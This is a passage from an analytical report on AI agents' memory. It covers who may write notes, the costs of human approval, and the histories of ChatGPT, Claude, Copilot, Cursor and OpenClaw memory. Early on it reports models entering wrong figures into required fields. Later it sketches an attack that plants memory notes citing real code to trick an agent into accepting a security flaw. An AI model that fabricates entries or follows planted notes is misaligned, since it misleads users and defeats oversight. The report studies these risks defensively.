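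The other four admitted that they could not tell, but when they had to fill in a required field, they entered the wrong figure 72% to 100% of the time. They never did so when the memory was empty. An order form with a required supplier field could have the same effect on the purchasing agent. Locking a note that lacks its source would make this worse, because the lock would protect the error and the evidence against it would be gone. A read-only note should therefore include the relevant words of the email or a link to them.

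### When the history outgrows the context window

Full context is impossible once the record exceeds what a model can read at one time. If transcripts are as long as those in REM, a window of one million tokens would hold 6 to 18 past tasks. A busy agent could exceed that in a week. It would then have to search the record, rely on summaries, or do both.

Search scales better than rereading, at least when the question contains a clue about where to look. In Peng's test, Pi read about 10,000 tokens per question, compared with 28,900 for full context. It is less obvious how an agent would search for a lesson that no single transcript states, such as a client's habit of changing orders late. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues accept that raw records alone cannot be enough in the long term and that agents will eventually need reliable summaries.

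Summaries also become cheaper per question as they are reused. In one of Lin and colleagues' benchmarks, where each history had about 200 questions, notes plus search used 7.3% of the input tokens that full histories did, even including the tokens used to write the notes. In LongMemEval-S, where each history has only one question, the saving disappeared. Peng calculated that with Opus 5.5, Mem0 would become cheaper than full context only after 596 questions about the same conversation.

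*When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) measured how many tokens memory systems use, including those spent repairing notes when the documents behind them change. The tasks used intensive care records, such as medication orders, and two small models of about 7 billion parameters. For short records, every memory system used at least twice as many tokens as rereading the documents. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens than rereading after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models stopped extracting facts early. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task used the fewest tokens at every length.

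Agents with long histories need summaries, but they don't need permission to overwrite the record. An agent can write a summary once and store it next to the record. When the summary becomes outdated, the system can replace it with a new one made from the record. The extra storage and occasional rereading cost money, but that cost should keep falling along with the price of running models.

### The cost of approving notes

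Human time will not get cheaper in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes 20 notes a day, and the account manager takes one minute to check each against its source. That adds up to about 83 hours in a year of 250 working days. If the manager's time costs the company $40 an hour, checking costs about $3,300 a year, or 67 cents a note. At three minutes a note, it costs $10,000 a year. For comparison, Pi with Opus 5.5 answered each of Peng's questions for less than 5 cents.

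Whether approval is worth this depends on how much damage it prevents. Let t be the time to check a note, w the cost of the reviewer's time, f the fraction of notes that are bad, c the fraction of bad notes that the reviewer catches, and L the average loss from a bad note that gets through. Review pays for itself when

fcL > tw.

If one note in 20 is bad and the manager catches half of those, L must be above about $27. A wrong standing order for office lamps could easily cost more than that, but a wrong note about somebody's favourite restaurant probably would not. If the manager clicks through the queue and catches only one bad note in ten, L must be above $133. The formula also leaves out good notes that the manager rejects and the harm done while useful notes wait for approval.

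These values of f and c are guesses. None of the experiments above measured how often people approve, correct or reject an agent's notes, or how their attention changes as the queue grows. Mao and colleagues' figure for notes that overstate a user's claim is no substitute for that data, because their simulated users pressed questionable claims on purpose.

Companies could save time by sending people only the notes that need human review. Wu and colleagues tested a similar approach on failed tasks, which went first to a stronger model, then to the same model with tools, and last to an "expert". The expert received 23% of the failures, and the agent reached 52.4% accuracy, nearly the 52.8% it reached when the expert received all of them. The expert was itself a language model standing in for a person, and it supplied solutions instead of checking notes, so the figure is only suggestive. If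 the same proportion held for notes, the manager's 83 hours would fall to about 19. Reviewing one batch a week might help further, since larger, less frequent consolidations produced better lessons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Vendors already sell memory partly as a way to save this labour. Anthropic mentions in its announcement that Netflix's agents carry corrections from one session to the next, so people don't have to update prompts and skills by hand. A rival can win customers with that offer even if its agent's notes are no better. Competition should therefore threaten approval queues well before unalterable records, which keep working without anyone's attention.

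## ChatGPT's memory and its rivals, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has never required ChatGPT's users to approve a memory before it takes effect. The first version's limits concerned when ChatGPT could write a note and whether it would later revise it, and OpenAI relaxed both between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic added a similar memory to Claude, and Google added one to Gemini. The order of events suggests that competition helped this kind of memory spread, but it is weaker evidence that competition made OpenAI adopt it.

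### How ChatGPT's memory changed

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced the first version of ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. ChatGPT kept a list of short notes, called saved memories, and used them in later chats. Users could ask it to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. They could read the list in their settings and delete any entry. From September 2024, after feedback from early users, ChatGPT showed users a "Memory updated" notice when the list changed.

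OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current system, says that the first version of ChatGPT's memory wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* goes further and reports that the original feature saved only what users explicitly told it to save, but the 2024 announcement contradicts this. The first version was therefore closer to self-edited memory with a cautious trigger than to human-curated memory.

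In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, used the chat history to update what ChatGPT remembered, without needing a cue. The list of saved memories remained, and users could turn off either source. But the list did not include what ChatGPT had inferred from old chats, and OpenAI suggested that users ask ChatGPT what it remembered. Paying users got this version first. Free users got a lighter one in June 2025, and people in Europe had to switch it on.

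OpenAI made a smaller change in October 2025, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT began ranking saved memories by how recent they were and how often the user raised the topic, and it moved less important ones into the background to keep the list from filling up. The update gave ChatGPT more control over the list, but users could turn the ranking off, override it for single entries, and restore earlier versions of their memories.

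The third step, "Dreaming V3", reached paying users in the United States on June 4, 2026, with free users and other countries to follow. It replaces the list with a summary that ChatGPT keeps rewriting. After a trip to Singapore, for example, a note that the user is going there in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026.

| | Saved memories (2024) | First dreaming system (April 2025) | Dreaming V3 (June 2026) |
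|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write | The user, by asking, and ChatGPT | The same, plus a background process | Mainly the background process, with corrections from the user |
| What triggered a write | A request or a strong cue in the chat | Also the contents of past chats | Past chats and the passage of time |
| What the user could see | The full list and, from September 2024, notices of changes | The saved list, and ChatGPT's own answers about the rest | A summary that omits some details, and sources for some answers |

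### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main complaint about saved memories was that they went stale. A user back from Singapore might ask for a takeaway that was still open and get restaurants in Singapore. Memories could also contradict each other. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes an OpenAI help page that gives the example of a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. Saved memories also omitted anything nobody had thought to save. These problems grew with scale, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some with histories covering several years.

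However, stale notes do not have to be rewritten. If a note reads "trip to Singapore, July 2026" and the model is given today's date, it can infer that the trip is over. Dates would also show that the sprained ankle came after the marathon plan. Rewriting saves the model from repeating these inferences in every chat, but it can introduce errors. If the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, changing "going" to "went" would record a trip that didn't happen.

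The missed context is a better argument against relying on explicit requests, because people rarely say which remarks will matter later. But it supports letting ChatGPT consult more of the record, which a system can do either by searching old chats or by summarising them.

### What the evaluations measured

OpenAI compared the paid versions of the three systems on three abilities. In the recall test, ChatGPT had to correctly use a fact about the user, such as which camera they own, to answer a prompt. In the preference test, it had to apply what it knew about the user, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. In the third test, the right answer depended on how much time had passed.

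The Decoder reports that recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The preference score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. In the last year, the score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The newest system still failed about one recall prompt in six and one time-sensitive prompt in four.

Of the 41.3 points that recall gained, 26.4 came when OpenAI added the background process and kept the saved list, and the other 14.9 came when it replaced the list in 2026. ChatGPT may therefore have gained more from access to past chats than from permission to rewrite everything. The best evidence for rewriting is the gain of almost 23 points on staying current, the problem it was meant to solve. Other changes could also explain some of the gains. Dreaming V3 came with twice the memory capacity for paying users, and OpenAI did not state in its description of the tests whether the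 same model answered the prompts in all three years.

These scores do not show how much a write restriction reduces performance. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to test a version of ChatGPT that searched unaltered chats and kept no rewritten summary. In Peng's test, strong models did as well when searching the record as when using extracted facts. But ChatGPT's histories are much longer, and a request for dinner suggestions contains few clues about which old chats to search, so the summary may well have an advantage there.

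The tests also used prompts where memory should help, so they would not show how often ChatGPT brings up a remembered detail where it does not belong, or how many false statements go unnoticed in a summary until a later question involves them.

### What Anthropic and Google did

Anthropic began with a more restrained design. In August 2025 it let Claude look through past chats when a user asked. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reports that a month later Claude began to remember preferences and projects without prompting, at first only for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans. The software developer Simon Willison said at the time that the new feature looked much more like OpenAI's approach than the earlier one had.

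Anthropic copied some of the controls as well. Its *Bringing memory to teams at work* describes memory as fully optional and introduces incognito chats, which Claude doesn't save to chat history or memory. ChatGPT had offered a similar feature, temporary chat, since February 2024. But Claude's users could view and edit a single summary of its memories in September 2025, about nine months before ChatGPT had a summary page. Competitors seem to copy each other's controls as readily as each other's automation, at least when users can see the controls.

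On March 2, 2026, Anthropic extended memory to Claude's free users and made it easier to import memories from other assistants. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep the many new users who had arrived in the previous few days, and that ChatGPT's free plan already had memory. Google followed on March 27 with an import tool for Gemini, announced in *Make the switch* (2026), and renamed Gemini's "past chats" feature "memory".

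### Import tools and the cost of switching

Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* is aimed at people who hesitate to leave an assistant that already has a record of their habits. The user gives the old assistant a prompt provided by Anthropic, then pastes the answer into Claude's memory settings. Anthropic advertises that this takes less than a minute. Gemini's tool works the same way, but users can also upload their full chat history from another assistant as a ZIP file.

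Let V be what the accumulated memory is worth to a user, r the share of that value an import recovers, and g the rival's advantage in everything else. Leaving aside the minute of copying, the user gains by switching when

g > (1 − r)V.

Suppose the memory is worth $60 a year to a user and the rival is otherwise worth $20 a year more. Without an import tool (r = 0), the user stays. If an import tool recovers 80% of the memory's value, switching costs the user only $12, so they leave.

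Import tools make it easier to switch assistants, which raises the stakes of every design choice, including the rules for writing memory. If one assistant asks users to approve each note and another doesn't, annoyed users can now leave more easily, so a company can lose more business over a restriction. But users who find a false or intrusive note can also leave more easily. Import tools therefore give users' existing preferences more weight, and they push companies to drop restrictions only if users value convenience more than control.

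The two kinds of import also differ in what they carry over. The copied text is one model's summary of its own memory, so the user's original words may be missing. A ZIP file of past chats preserves those words, and the new assistant can reread them. But the copy-and-paste method shows the user the whole text before it takes effect, so they could correct it. Few people will probably do so if they are trying to finish in under a minute.

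### Did competition cause the change?

The case for competitive pressure is fairly strong for Anthropic and Google. Within a month, Anthropic went from searching chats on request to automatic memory similar to that of ChatGPT, the market leader. It gave memory to free users after ChatGPT did, while it was trying to keep newcomers. Both companies openly aimed their import tools at people who used another assistant. *AI memory explained*, a July 2026 article by Kumari in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, describes memory as a way for Apple, Google and OpenAI to compete on how well they understand their users.

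But people also switched assistants for reasons other than memory. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions Claude's coding abilities and anger at OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as reasons to leave ChatGPT. According to the article, the main obstacle to leaving was the saved context, and the import tool removed that obstacle. A user who switches for these reasons may have no opinion on how freely an assistant should rewrite its notes.

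The evidence is less clear for OpenAI because it usually moved first. Its background process started in April 2025, five months before Claude had automatic memory. Dreaming V3 arrived about three months after Anthropic's import tool, but it continued the 2025 design. OpenAI could still have had a competitive motive, since either firm in the earlier two-firm game could have been the first to drop its restriction. The dates are consistent with that motive, but also with OpenAI improving its product for other reasons.

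User demand is one such reason, and the cost of computing is another. Even a company without rivals would hear complaints if its assistant recommended restaurants on the wrong continent. OpenAI reports that it cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users by a factor of about five, and that only then could it offer them a version that was good enough and affordable. This explains the timing of the free version better than any rival's announcement does. It also suggests that some of the early limits had little to do with safety. If ChatGPT wrote notes only during conversations partly because constant background processing was too expensive, that limit was bound to disappear once the cost fell.

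Advertising may have played a part as well. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on its Free and Go plans in the United States. If users allow personalised ads, it uses their past chats and memories to choose which ads to show. Remembering more about free users could therefore bring in money directly. But OpenAI does not give this as a reason, and Dreaming V3 went first to Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads.

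Little of this looks like a race to the bottom, because OpenAI presents the old limits as defects it was glad to fix. OpenAI might well have said the same in public if it had private doubts, but nothing in the public timeline points to a safeguard it wanted to keep. A simpler explanation is that most of the pressure came from what users wanted and what OpenAI could afford, and that competition spread the result to other companies faster.

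### What users can still control

Several controls remained after the change, and OpenAI added others in 2026. The table is based on OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* and on the release notes.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the summary | Changes what the summary contains | Details that the summary does not show |
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
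| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the memories in the summary and turns memory off | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Temporary chat | Creates no memories | Nothing, unless the user saves the chat |
| Project-only memory | Separates a project's memory from other chats | Memory within the project |
| Return to saved memories | Brings back the list of separate entries | ChatGPT's ability to save details unasked, where available |

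Two of ChatGPT's current options are stricter than its 2024 memory system. Since August 2026, a user can start a temporary chat that draws on existing memories but cannot add to or change them. A user can also turn memory off and rely on custom instructions, which the user writes and ChatGPT follows in every chat. Competition has not shrunk this small memory written entirely by a person. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its limit from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for most paying users.

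To remove a fact completely, the user must delete the memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any copy in other chats, files or connected apps. Otherwise the background process may find the fact again in whatever remains. Wang and colleagues described the same problem in agents that infer a deleted rule from records of when they followed it.

### Whether an option still restrains

A user who chooses temporary chats or turns memory off is as well protected as they would be under a general rule, as long as the option exists. A company can also keep an option more easily than a general rule, because an option doesn't drive away customers who prefer convenience. In the earlier model's terms, the firm keeps the restriction available while s stays close to zero. This may be reasonable for personal preferences about hotels and dinner, where the user gets the benefit and suffers most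 of the mistakes.

Its weakness is that most people keep the default. Users who have the new system now get automatic updating by default, and those who never open the settings have no restriction at all. A popular choice can also become the default. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default permission for people who connect health data to ChatGPT, so that ChatGPT could use the data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of the health feature's users had already chosen this setting. The permission covered reading data rather than writing memories, but the same reasoning could apply to any memory control that only a minority uses.

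Companies can also withdraw an option. OpenAI now calls saved memories the "legacy" system, and in March 2026 it gave a week's notice that it would remove the legacy version of another feature, deep research. Anthropic has already retired an older form of Claude's memory. Its *How does Claude's memory work* explains that the company moved users to the new system and let them export the text of their old memories until September 9, 2026.

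A memory setting is a firmer restriction when someone other than the user controls it. Parents can turn off memory for a teenager's linked account, and the owner of a company account can turn it off for the whole organisation. The most cautious default is in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, where the new memory stays off until an administrator makes it available. OpenAI's contract terms for protecting patient data do not cover the feature, and the company tells these customers not to enter such data while using it.

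## Coding assistants and agents that users run themselves

Competitive pressure on write restrictions should be easier to see in coding assistants than in most products, because developers can easily switch between several assistants that work on the same code. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor each handled memory differently in 2025 and 2026. By the end of 2026 all three let agents write notes for later sessions, as did OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. However, Copilot's agents check a note about the code against the code itself before using it, which partly serves the same purpose as a write restriction.

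### Claude Code's two memories

Claude Code at first relied on CLAUDE.md, a text file in which users write instructions such as build commands and coding standards. Users had to update the file themselves or have Claude draft it with a special command. In February 2026 Anthropic added auto memory, notes that Claude writes as it works. It was on by default, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks*.

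According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the project's CLAUDE.md file in full at the start of a session, up to 4 MiB. It loads only an index of auto memory, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The index has one line per note, and the notes are in separate files that Claude opens when it needs them. The human-written CLAUDE.md has far more guaranteed room, though Anthropic recommends keeping it under 200 lines too, because Claude follows long files less reliably.

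Claude saves the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, project decisions and deadlines, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. It skips anything it can work out from the code. In April 2026 Anthropic still listed build commands and debugging insights among the uses of auto memory, but Claude now leaves out debugging fixes. This narrower scope fits Chen and colleagues' finding that strong models gain little from records of past fixes. The change limits what the agent chooses to save, but the agent still doesn't need anyone's permission to save it.

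Users can turn off auto memory with the /memory command, in a single project's settings, or through an environment variable. The notes are plain text files that users can read, correct or delete, and Claude Code displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when the agent writes notes.

Two details of the design could make errors harder to find. If the index grows past its limit, Claude Code accepts the new entry but returns an error prompting Claude to rewrite the index. Repeated rewriting damaged notes in the experiments described earlier, although in Claude Code it mostly affects one-line index entries. Claude Code also deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until somebody edits or deletes them, so a developer who doubts a year-old note may have no transcript to check it against.

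CLAUDE.md is also writable. Claude will add to it if the user asks, and the model can fail to follow what it says. For firmer control, companies can install a CLAUDE.md that individual users cannot switch off. Separate settings can block particular tools or file paths regardless of what the model decides. A company could use these settings to stop the agent from editing its instructions, but an administrator would have to set up that restriction.

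### How Copilot checks its notes

GitHub introduced Copilot Memory more cautiously, releasing it in January 2026 as a preview that users of paid plans had to switch on. In March, GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*), but it stayed off by default for organisations. According to GitHub's current documentation, an administrator must enable the feature before members can use it, and each member can then opt out. It is still officially a preview.

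Copilot's notes belong to a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and its history. In an engineering post, GitHub gives the example of a developer who changes a version number in three files at once. Copilot, reviewing the change, concludes that the three numbers must always match and calls a tool to save that as a note. The note contains the fact, the reason it matters, and citations to the exact line in each file. Copilot can save notes only while working for somebody with permission to change the repository, and can use them only in that repository.

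When another session starts, the system puts the repository's most recent notes into the agent's prompt. Before relying on a note, the agent opens the cited lines in the version of the code it is working on. If they support the note, the agent uses it and may save it again with a new date. If the code contradicts the note, or the cited lines no longer exist, the agent's instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. The system deletes any note that goes unused for 28 days, and each successful check and use can restart that period.

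GitHub had considered a background service to merge duplicates, settle conflicts and remove stale notes. It judged that this would be complicated and expensive at its scale, and agents would still have needed to check notes when reading them. Programmers often develop versions of the same code in parallel, called branches, and some are never merged into the main version. A note can be true on one branch and false on another, so even a careful person approving it when it was written could not know whether it would be true wherever an agent later read it.

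As GitHub describes the design, agents correct notes by storing new ones, and the system deletes unused notes after 28 days. A similar arrangement beat free rewriting on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, though GitHub chose it mainly to save money and engineering effort. A correct note about a procedure that the team follows once a year will be gone by the time they need it. A false note can stay indefinitely if it keeps passing the check.

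Checking a note when the agent reads it also costs much less than human approval. GitHub found that the check took a few read operations and added no significant delay. At the earlier rate of 67 cents for a one-minute human check, an automatic check that cost half a cent would have to run more than 130 times on the same note to cost more. However, the model doing the check may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the note. The check also depends on the agent following its instructions, whereas a read-only store does not.

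The method works best when something outside the memory can show whether a note is true, as the code can for a fact about code. Copilot also stores users' personal preferences, sometimes citing a quotation from the user, and the agent has to judge whether these still apply. The purchasing agent would have to make the same judgement about its note on supplier X. If the note cited the March email, checking it would recover the missing words "for this order", but would not reveal that the client fell out with the supplier in June.

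GitHub kept human approval in Copilot's command-line tool, where a permission prompt appears before the agent stores a note. An update announced in GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), published two months after the change of default, made the prompt state whether the note will be private to the user or visible to everyone who works on the repository. The update also let administrators switch off a repository's shared notes, which stops agents from storing or reading them but does not delete existing ones.

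### What GitHub's tests measured

GitHub tested the check by planting false notes in repositories. Each note contradicted the code and cited lines that were irrelevant or did not exist. GitHub reports that in every case the agents looked up the citations, found the contradiction and stored a correction. It does not say how many cases it tested or which models it used.

These lies were fairly easy to catch. A more careful attacker would cite a real line of code that appears to support the note. Suppose a form on a company's website doesn't check what users type, and a planted note cites the form's code and claims that the security team approved this. The agent would open the file, see that the check is missing, and might accept the whole note. Planting a note is harder because only someone with permission to change the code can start the work, but that person may still ask Copilot to handle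 text an outsider wrote.

GitHub also tested how useful the memory was under poor conditions. Agents filled it while working on old tasks, and GitHub deliberately included many notes from abandoned branches. Copilot then reviewed a separate set of proposed changes. With memory, precision (the share of its comments that were right) rose by 3% and recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

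The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which the tools had memory for some real users and not for others. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. They gave positive feedback on 77% of review comments with memory and 75% without. GitHub reports p < 0.00001 for both differences. It gives no sample sizes, but a two-point gap reaches that level only with many thousands of ratings in each group, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference in merge rates is large in practice, because the share of unmerged changes fell from 17% to 10%.

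Both experiments compare memory with no memory, so they do not show how much the checking contributed or whether a file of human-written instructions would have done as well. Merging is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a developer can merge code with a hidden fault. But the results weaken one premise of the prediction that competition will remove restrictions, because a vendor whose agents must confirm each note before using it can still advertise a gain that customers will notice.

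### Cursor's withdrawal of Memories

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, first had agent-written memory and then gave it up for a time. Cursor's *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install* introduced Memories in June 2025 as a beta feature that users had to enable. It saved facts from conversations separately for each user and project. A month later, Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab* announced the general release and added an approval step for memories generated by a background process, "to preserve trust". Cursor said on its forum that users could edit and approve memories before the agent used them. Cursor therefore chose human-curated memory voluntarily, in a fiercely competitive market.

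Some businesses could not use Cursor's memory feature because Cursor kept memories on its own servers and at first did not offer them in privacy mode. In the forum thread *0.51*, developers objected that their confidentiality agreements ruled out using it.

The Memories feature was also unreliable. In *Cursor memory doesn't longer work*, from October 2025, two users recovered their lost memories only by returning to an older version. In November, a user of version 2.0.77 reported in *Agents have lost access to memory capability* that the agent could see old memories but had no tool for saving new ones. A staff member replied that this was a known and recurring problem.

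Later that month, Cursor removed Memories in version 2.1. A staff member confirmed in *Are my memories gone?* (2025) that the removal was intentional and told users to export their memories into Rules, instruction files that people write themselves. In *Memories not showing*, one user replied that the export command was missing from their copy of Cursor.

Cursor's staff then gave conflicting accounts of what had been removed. In January 2026, in the thread *Memory tool dissapeared*, a staff member wrote that only the interface was gone and that users could still manage memories by asking the agent. Users replied that their agents had no such tool. *Can't clear memories*, a thread from around the same time, mostly resolves the conflict. Agents used by people in that thread could still list old memories with their ID numbers but could not delete them. The staff member first suggested asking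 the agent and, when that failed, advised going back to version 2.0.77, deleting the memories and updating again. One user confirmed that this worked.

Most likely, version 2.1 removed the settings page, the agents' tool for writing memories was already missing or disappeared with it, and old memories continued to enter the prompt for at least some users. This accidentally left those users with a read-only memory, and a bad one, because they could not edit it either. One of them had to begin every chat by telling the agent to ignore its memories.

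Cursor's staff did not explain in these threads why the company removed Memories. The repeated faults and the overlap with Rules are probable reasons. Cursor was also cutting other features. In version 2.0 it had removed the option to add past chats to a prompt, as a staff member explained in *What happened to Past Chats?*, and it removed custom modes along with Memories. Nothing in the threads suggests that Cursor removed Memories because agent-written notes were unsafe.

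Many users who posted were angry. One had written a memory after each of the agent's mistakes and considered the collection a competitive advantage. Another complained that Cursor had removed the feature instead of fixing it. In *Custom modes and memories gone in 2.1*, a teacher threatened to recommend that students leave Cursor, though mainly because of custom modes. Some users adapted quickly. The one who had written a memory after each mistake exported the collection, decided that memories were almost the same as rule files, and thanked the staff. Another installed an add-on that gave the agent a different memory, so that agent could still write notes. People who come to a support forum usually have a complaint, so these posts are weak evidence of how most customers felt.

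In 2026, Cursor first let agents search past conversations, so they could recover facts without writing notes. That autumn, it brought back agent-written memory with the launch of Projects, in which many agents work on one large task for months. The agents record what they learn about the code, and about how the user likes to work, in shared files that later agents read. The launch announcement mentions no approval step like the one from 2025, and a mistake in these files could spread further than one in the old Memories because a project can involve thousands of agents.

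SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on November 30. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor kept many of its features and that SpaceX's own terminal tool now runs on Cursor's software. TecnoAndroid's *Grok Build, il nuovo nome di Cursor* (2026) adds that the terminal tool gained memory between sessions, but the article does not explain who writes that memory or whether users approve it.

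### OpenClaw, where the user sets the rules

The vendor of a commercial product decides which restrictions users can lift. No vendor has that control over OpenClaw, which connects messaging services to an AI agent, because anyone can download it, run it on their own machine and change its code. Bau Lab is an academic group that runs several OpenClaw agents. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that keep their own files and memory, install tools they need and write down what they learn.

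OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a memory made of plain text files. One file holds the user's preferences, another holds long-term facts and decisions, and a new file each day holds working notes. A background process, which OpenClaw also calls dreaming, moves useful material from the daily notes into long-term memory.

In spring 2026, OpenClaw had dreaming off by default. When a user turned it on, it scored each candidate note as

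score = 0.30R + 0.24F + 0.15Q + 0.15T + 0.10D + 0.06C,

where R is how relevant the note was when the agent retrieved it, F is how often it came up, Q is how many different queries or days it came up in, T is how recent it is, D is how strongly it recurred over several days, and C is how many concepts it touches. Notes that passed the thresholds went to the end of the long-term file. None of the six terms measures whether a note is true. "The client prefers supplier X" would score well if the agent looked it up for every order.

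By November, OpenClaw had turned dreaming on by default and allowed the process to rewrite existing notes instead of only adding new ones. A model now chooses which entries to merge and which to replace, and the system falls back to adding notes at the end if the model's decision is invalid. OpenClaw loosened both restrictions within about half a year.

OpenClaw kept or introduced other limits, though. Text from untrusted sources cannot pass through dreaming into long-term memory, and OpenClaw does not automatically load memory files that it has recorded as untrusted. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, the agent can save important facts. With the built-in memory, the agent can only add to that day's note during this step. If it copies in paragraphs that are already there, OpenClaw rejects the write. The step does not run if the user has given the agent read-only access to its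 workspace.

A user can turn off dreaming or the saving step with one line of configuration. They can also remove the filter on untrusted text by changing the code, and no vendor would notice or object. These limits have lasted anyway, probably because they barely inconvenience users. The filter prevents a stranger's email from becoming a standing instruction, and the ban on duplicates keeps the daily note short. Users have little reason to remove either, unless the filter blocks something they want the agent to learn.

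Self-run agents also limit how tightly vendors can restrict memory in their own products. OpenClaw can import notes written by Claude Code and two other agents. It copies them to a separate folder, where the agent can search them, and leaves the originals unchanged. A developer who finds a commercial assistant's memory too restricted can move the notes to OpenClaw and set different rules.

### Why the defaults changed

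The table compares the four products at the end of 2026.

| Product | Who writes the notes | Default | Main limit on bad notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user in CLAUDE.md, the agent in auto memory | On | The user can read, edit and delete them |
| GitHub Copilot | The agent | On for individuals, off for organisations until an administrator enables it | A check against the code, and deletion after 28 days without use |
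| Cursor, now Grok Build | Users in Rules, agents in Projects | Projects reached all users as a beta | No approval step announced for Projects |
| OpenClaw | The agent and a background process | On | A filter on untrusted text, which the user can remove |

Copilot changed its default only weeks after Claude Code launched auto memory with the same default, which is consistent with GitHub responding to a rival. But GitHub also had its own favourable results by then, and OpenClaw moved in the same direction without subscriptions to protect. This does not rule out competition, since open-source projects also compete for users, but it makes it more likely that the changes share another cause, developers' dislike of maintaining instruction files. GitHub lists less manual maintenance among the benefits of Copilot Memory, and Anthropic says auto memory lets Claude learn from corrections without effort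 from the user.

Cursor comes closest to a test of what happens when one company goes against the trend. For most of a year it offered no working agent-written memory of the old kind while its rivals were adding theirs. Some users threatened to leave, but there are no figures on how many did, and SpaceX still found the business attractive enough to buy. Cursor should have suffered badly if memory decided which assistant developers chose, so the amount of business at stake over memory alone (s in the earlier model) may have been small compared with what Cursor could win or lose through its speed and choice of models.

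The clearest restriction left in this market is GitHub's requirement that an administrator agree before a company's developers get Copilot Memory. Individual developers get it unless they opt out. Both groups use the same agents for the same kind of work, but a company's shared notes affect everyone who works on its code, and the administrator is responsible for the result.

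## Business agents with read-only stores and audit logs

A write restriction stops an agent from making a bad change to its memory, while an audit log only helps the company find the change and undo it. Surveys and security guidance from 2025 and 2026 show that businesses want both, but vendors have mostly given them logs and off switches. The main exception is Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service developers use to run Claude agents on long tasks, which also lets customers make a memory store read-only.

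### Permissions in Managed Agents

Anthropic added built-in memory to Managed Agents in April 2026. Its 2025 memory tool let Claude create, edit and delete files, but the developer's own program carried out each operation, as Anthropic explained at the time. A developer who wanted read-only memory had to write code to refuse edits. In Managed Agents, read-only memory is a single setting, so the restriction is much easier for customers to adopt.

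A session can have up to eight stores, each with its own access setting, and Anthropic recommends separate stores for memory with different owners or access rules. The purchasing company could attach its list of approved suppliers as read-only and its notes on one client as writable. If several sessions can write to the same store, one agent's change soon reaches the others.

The read-only setting applies to a session, not to the store. Another session may have write access to the same store, and people can still edit it through Anthropic's website or their own programs. A company could let 49 agents read its supplier rules and a fiftieth maintain them. Archiving a store is the only way to lock it permanently, but new sessions can't use an archived store.

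According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the log records whether each change created, modified or deleted a note, and whether it came from an agent's session, a person or another program. An entry for a session does not name the person who started it, so the company has to look that up separately. To roll back a change, a developer retrieves the old text and saves it as a new version. Developers can also redact an old version, for example to remove a leaked password, which erases the text but keeps the record of who changed the note and when.

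The customer decides how many of these controls to use, and Anthropic sells learning and control together. Rakuten credited memory with a large fall in errors, and also said in Anthropic's announcement that the learning stayed under its control because it could observe the memory. Anthropic advises limiting write access for the more mundane purpose of helping developers see which sessions are filling up a store.

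Approval before a change takes effect is optional too. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, Anthropic's version of consolidation, which lets customers choose whether updates happen automatically or wait for their review.

### What administrators can do in ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Office assistants mostly remember things about individual employees. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, each memory in ChatGPT Business belongs to one account and cannot be shared with colleagues. If the owner turns memory off for the whole company, everyone's saved memories are also deleted.

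ChatGPT Enterprise has finer controls. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one switch for shared memory and another for improved memory, which ChatGPT continually rewrites. Administrators can set each switch by role. For instance, they could allow improved memory for the sales team but not for the lawyers.

Within months of launching ChatGPT's memory feature, OpenAI announced an interface through which companies could retrieve conversations, files and memories (*New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, 2024). It built the interface for customers in finance, healthcare, law and government that must meet logging and audit requirements. The service now also includes append-only activity logs, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days. Customers who need them for longer must download them. The memory itself can still be freely rewritten.

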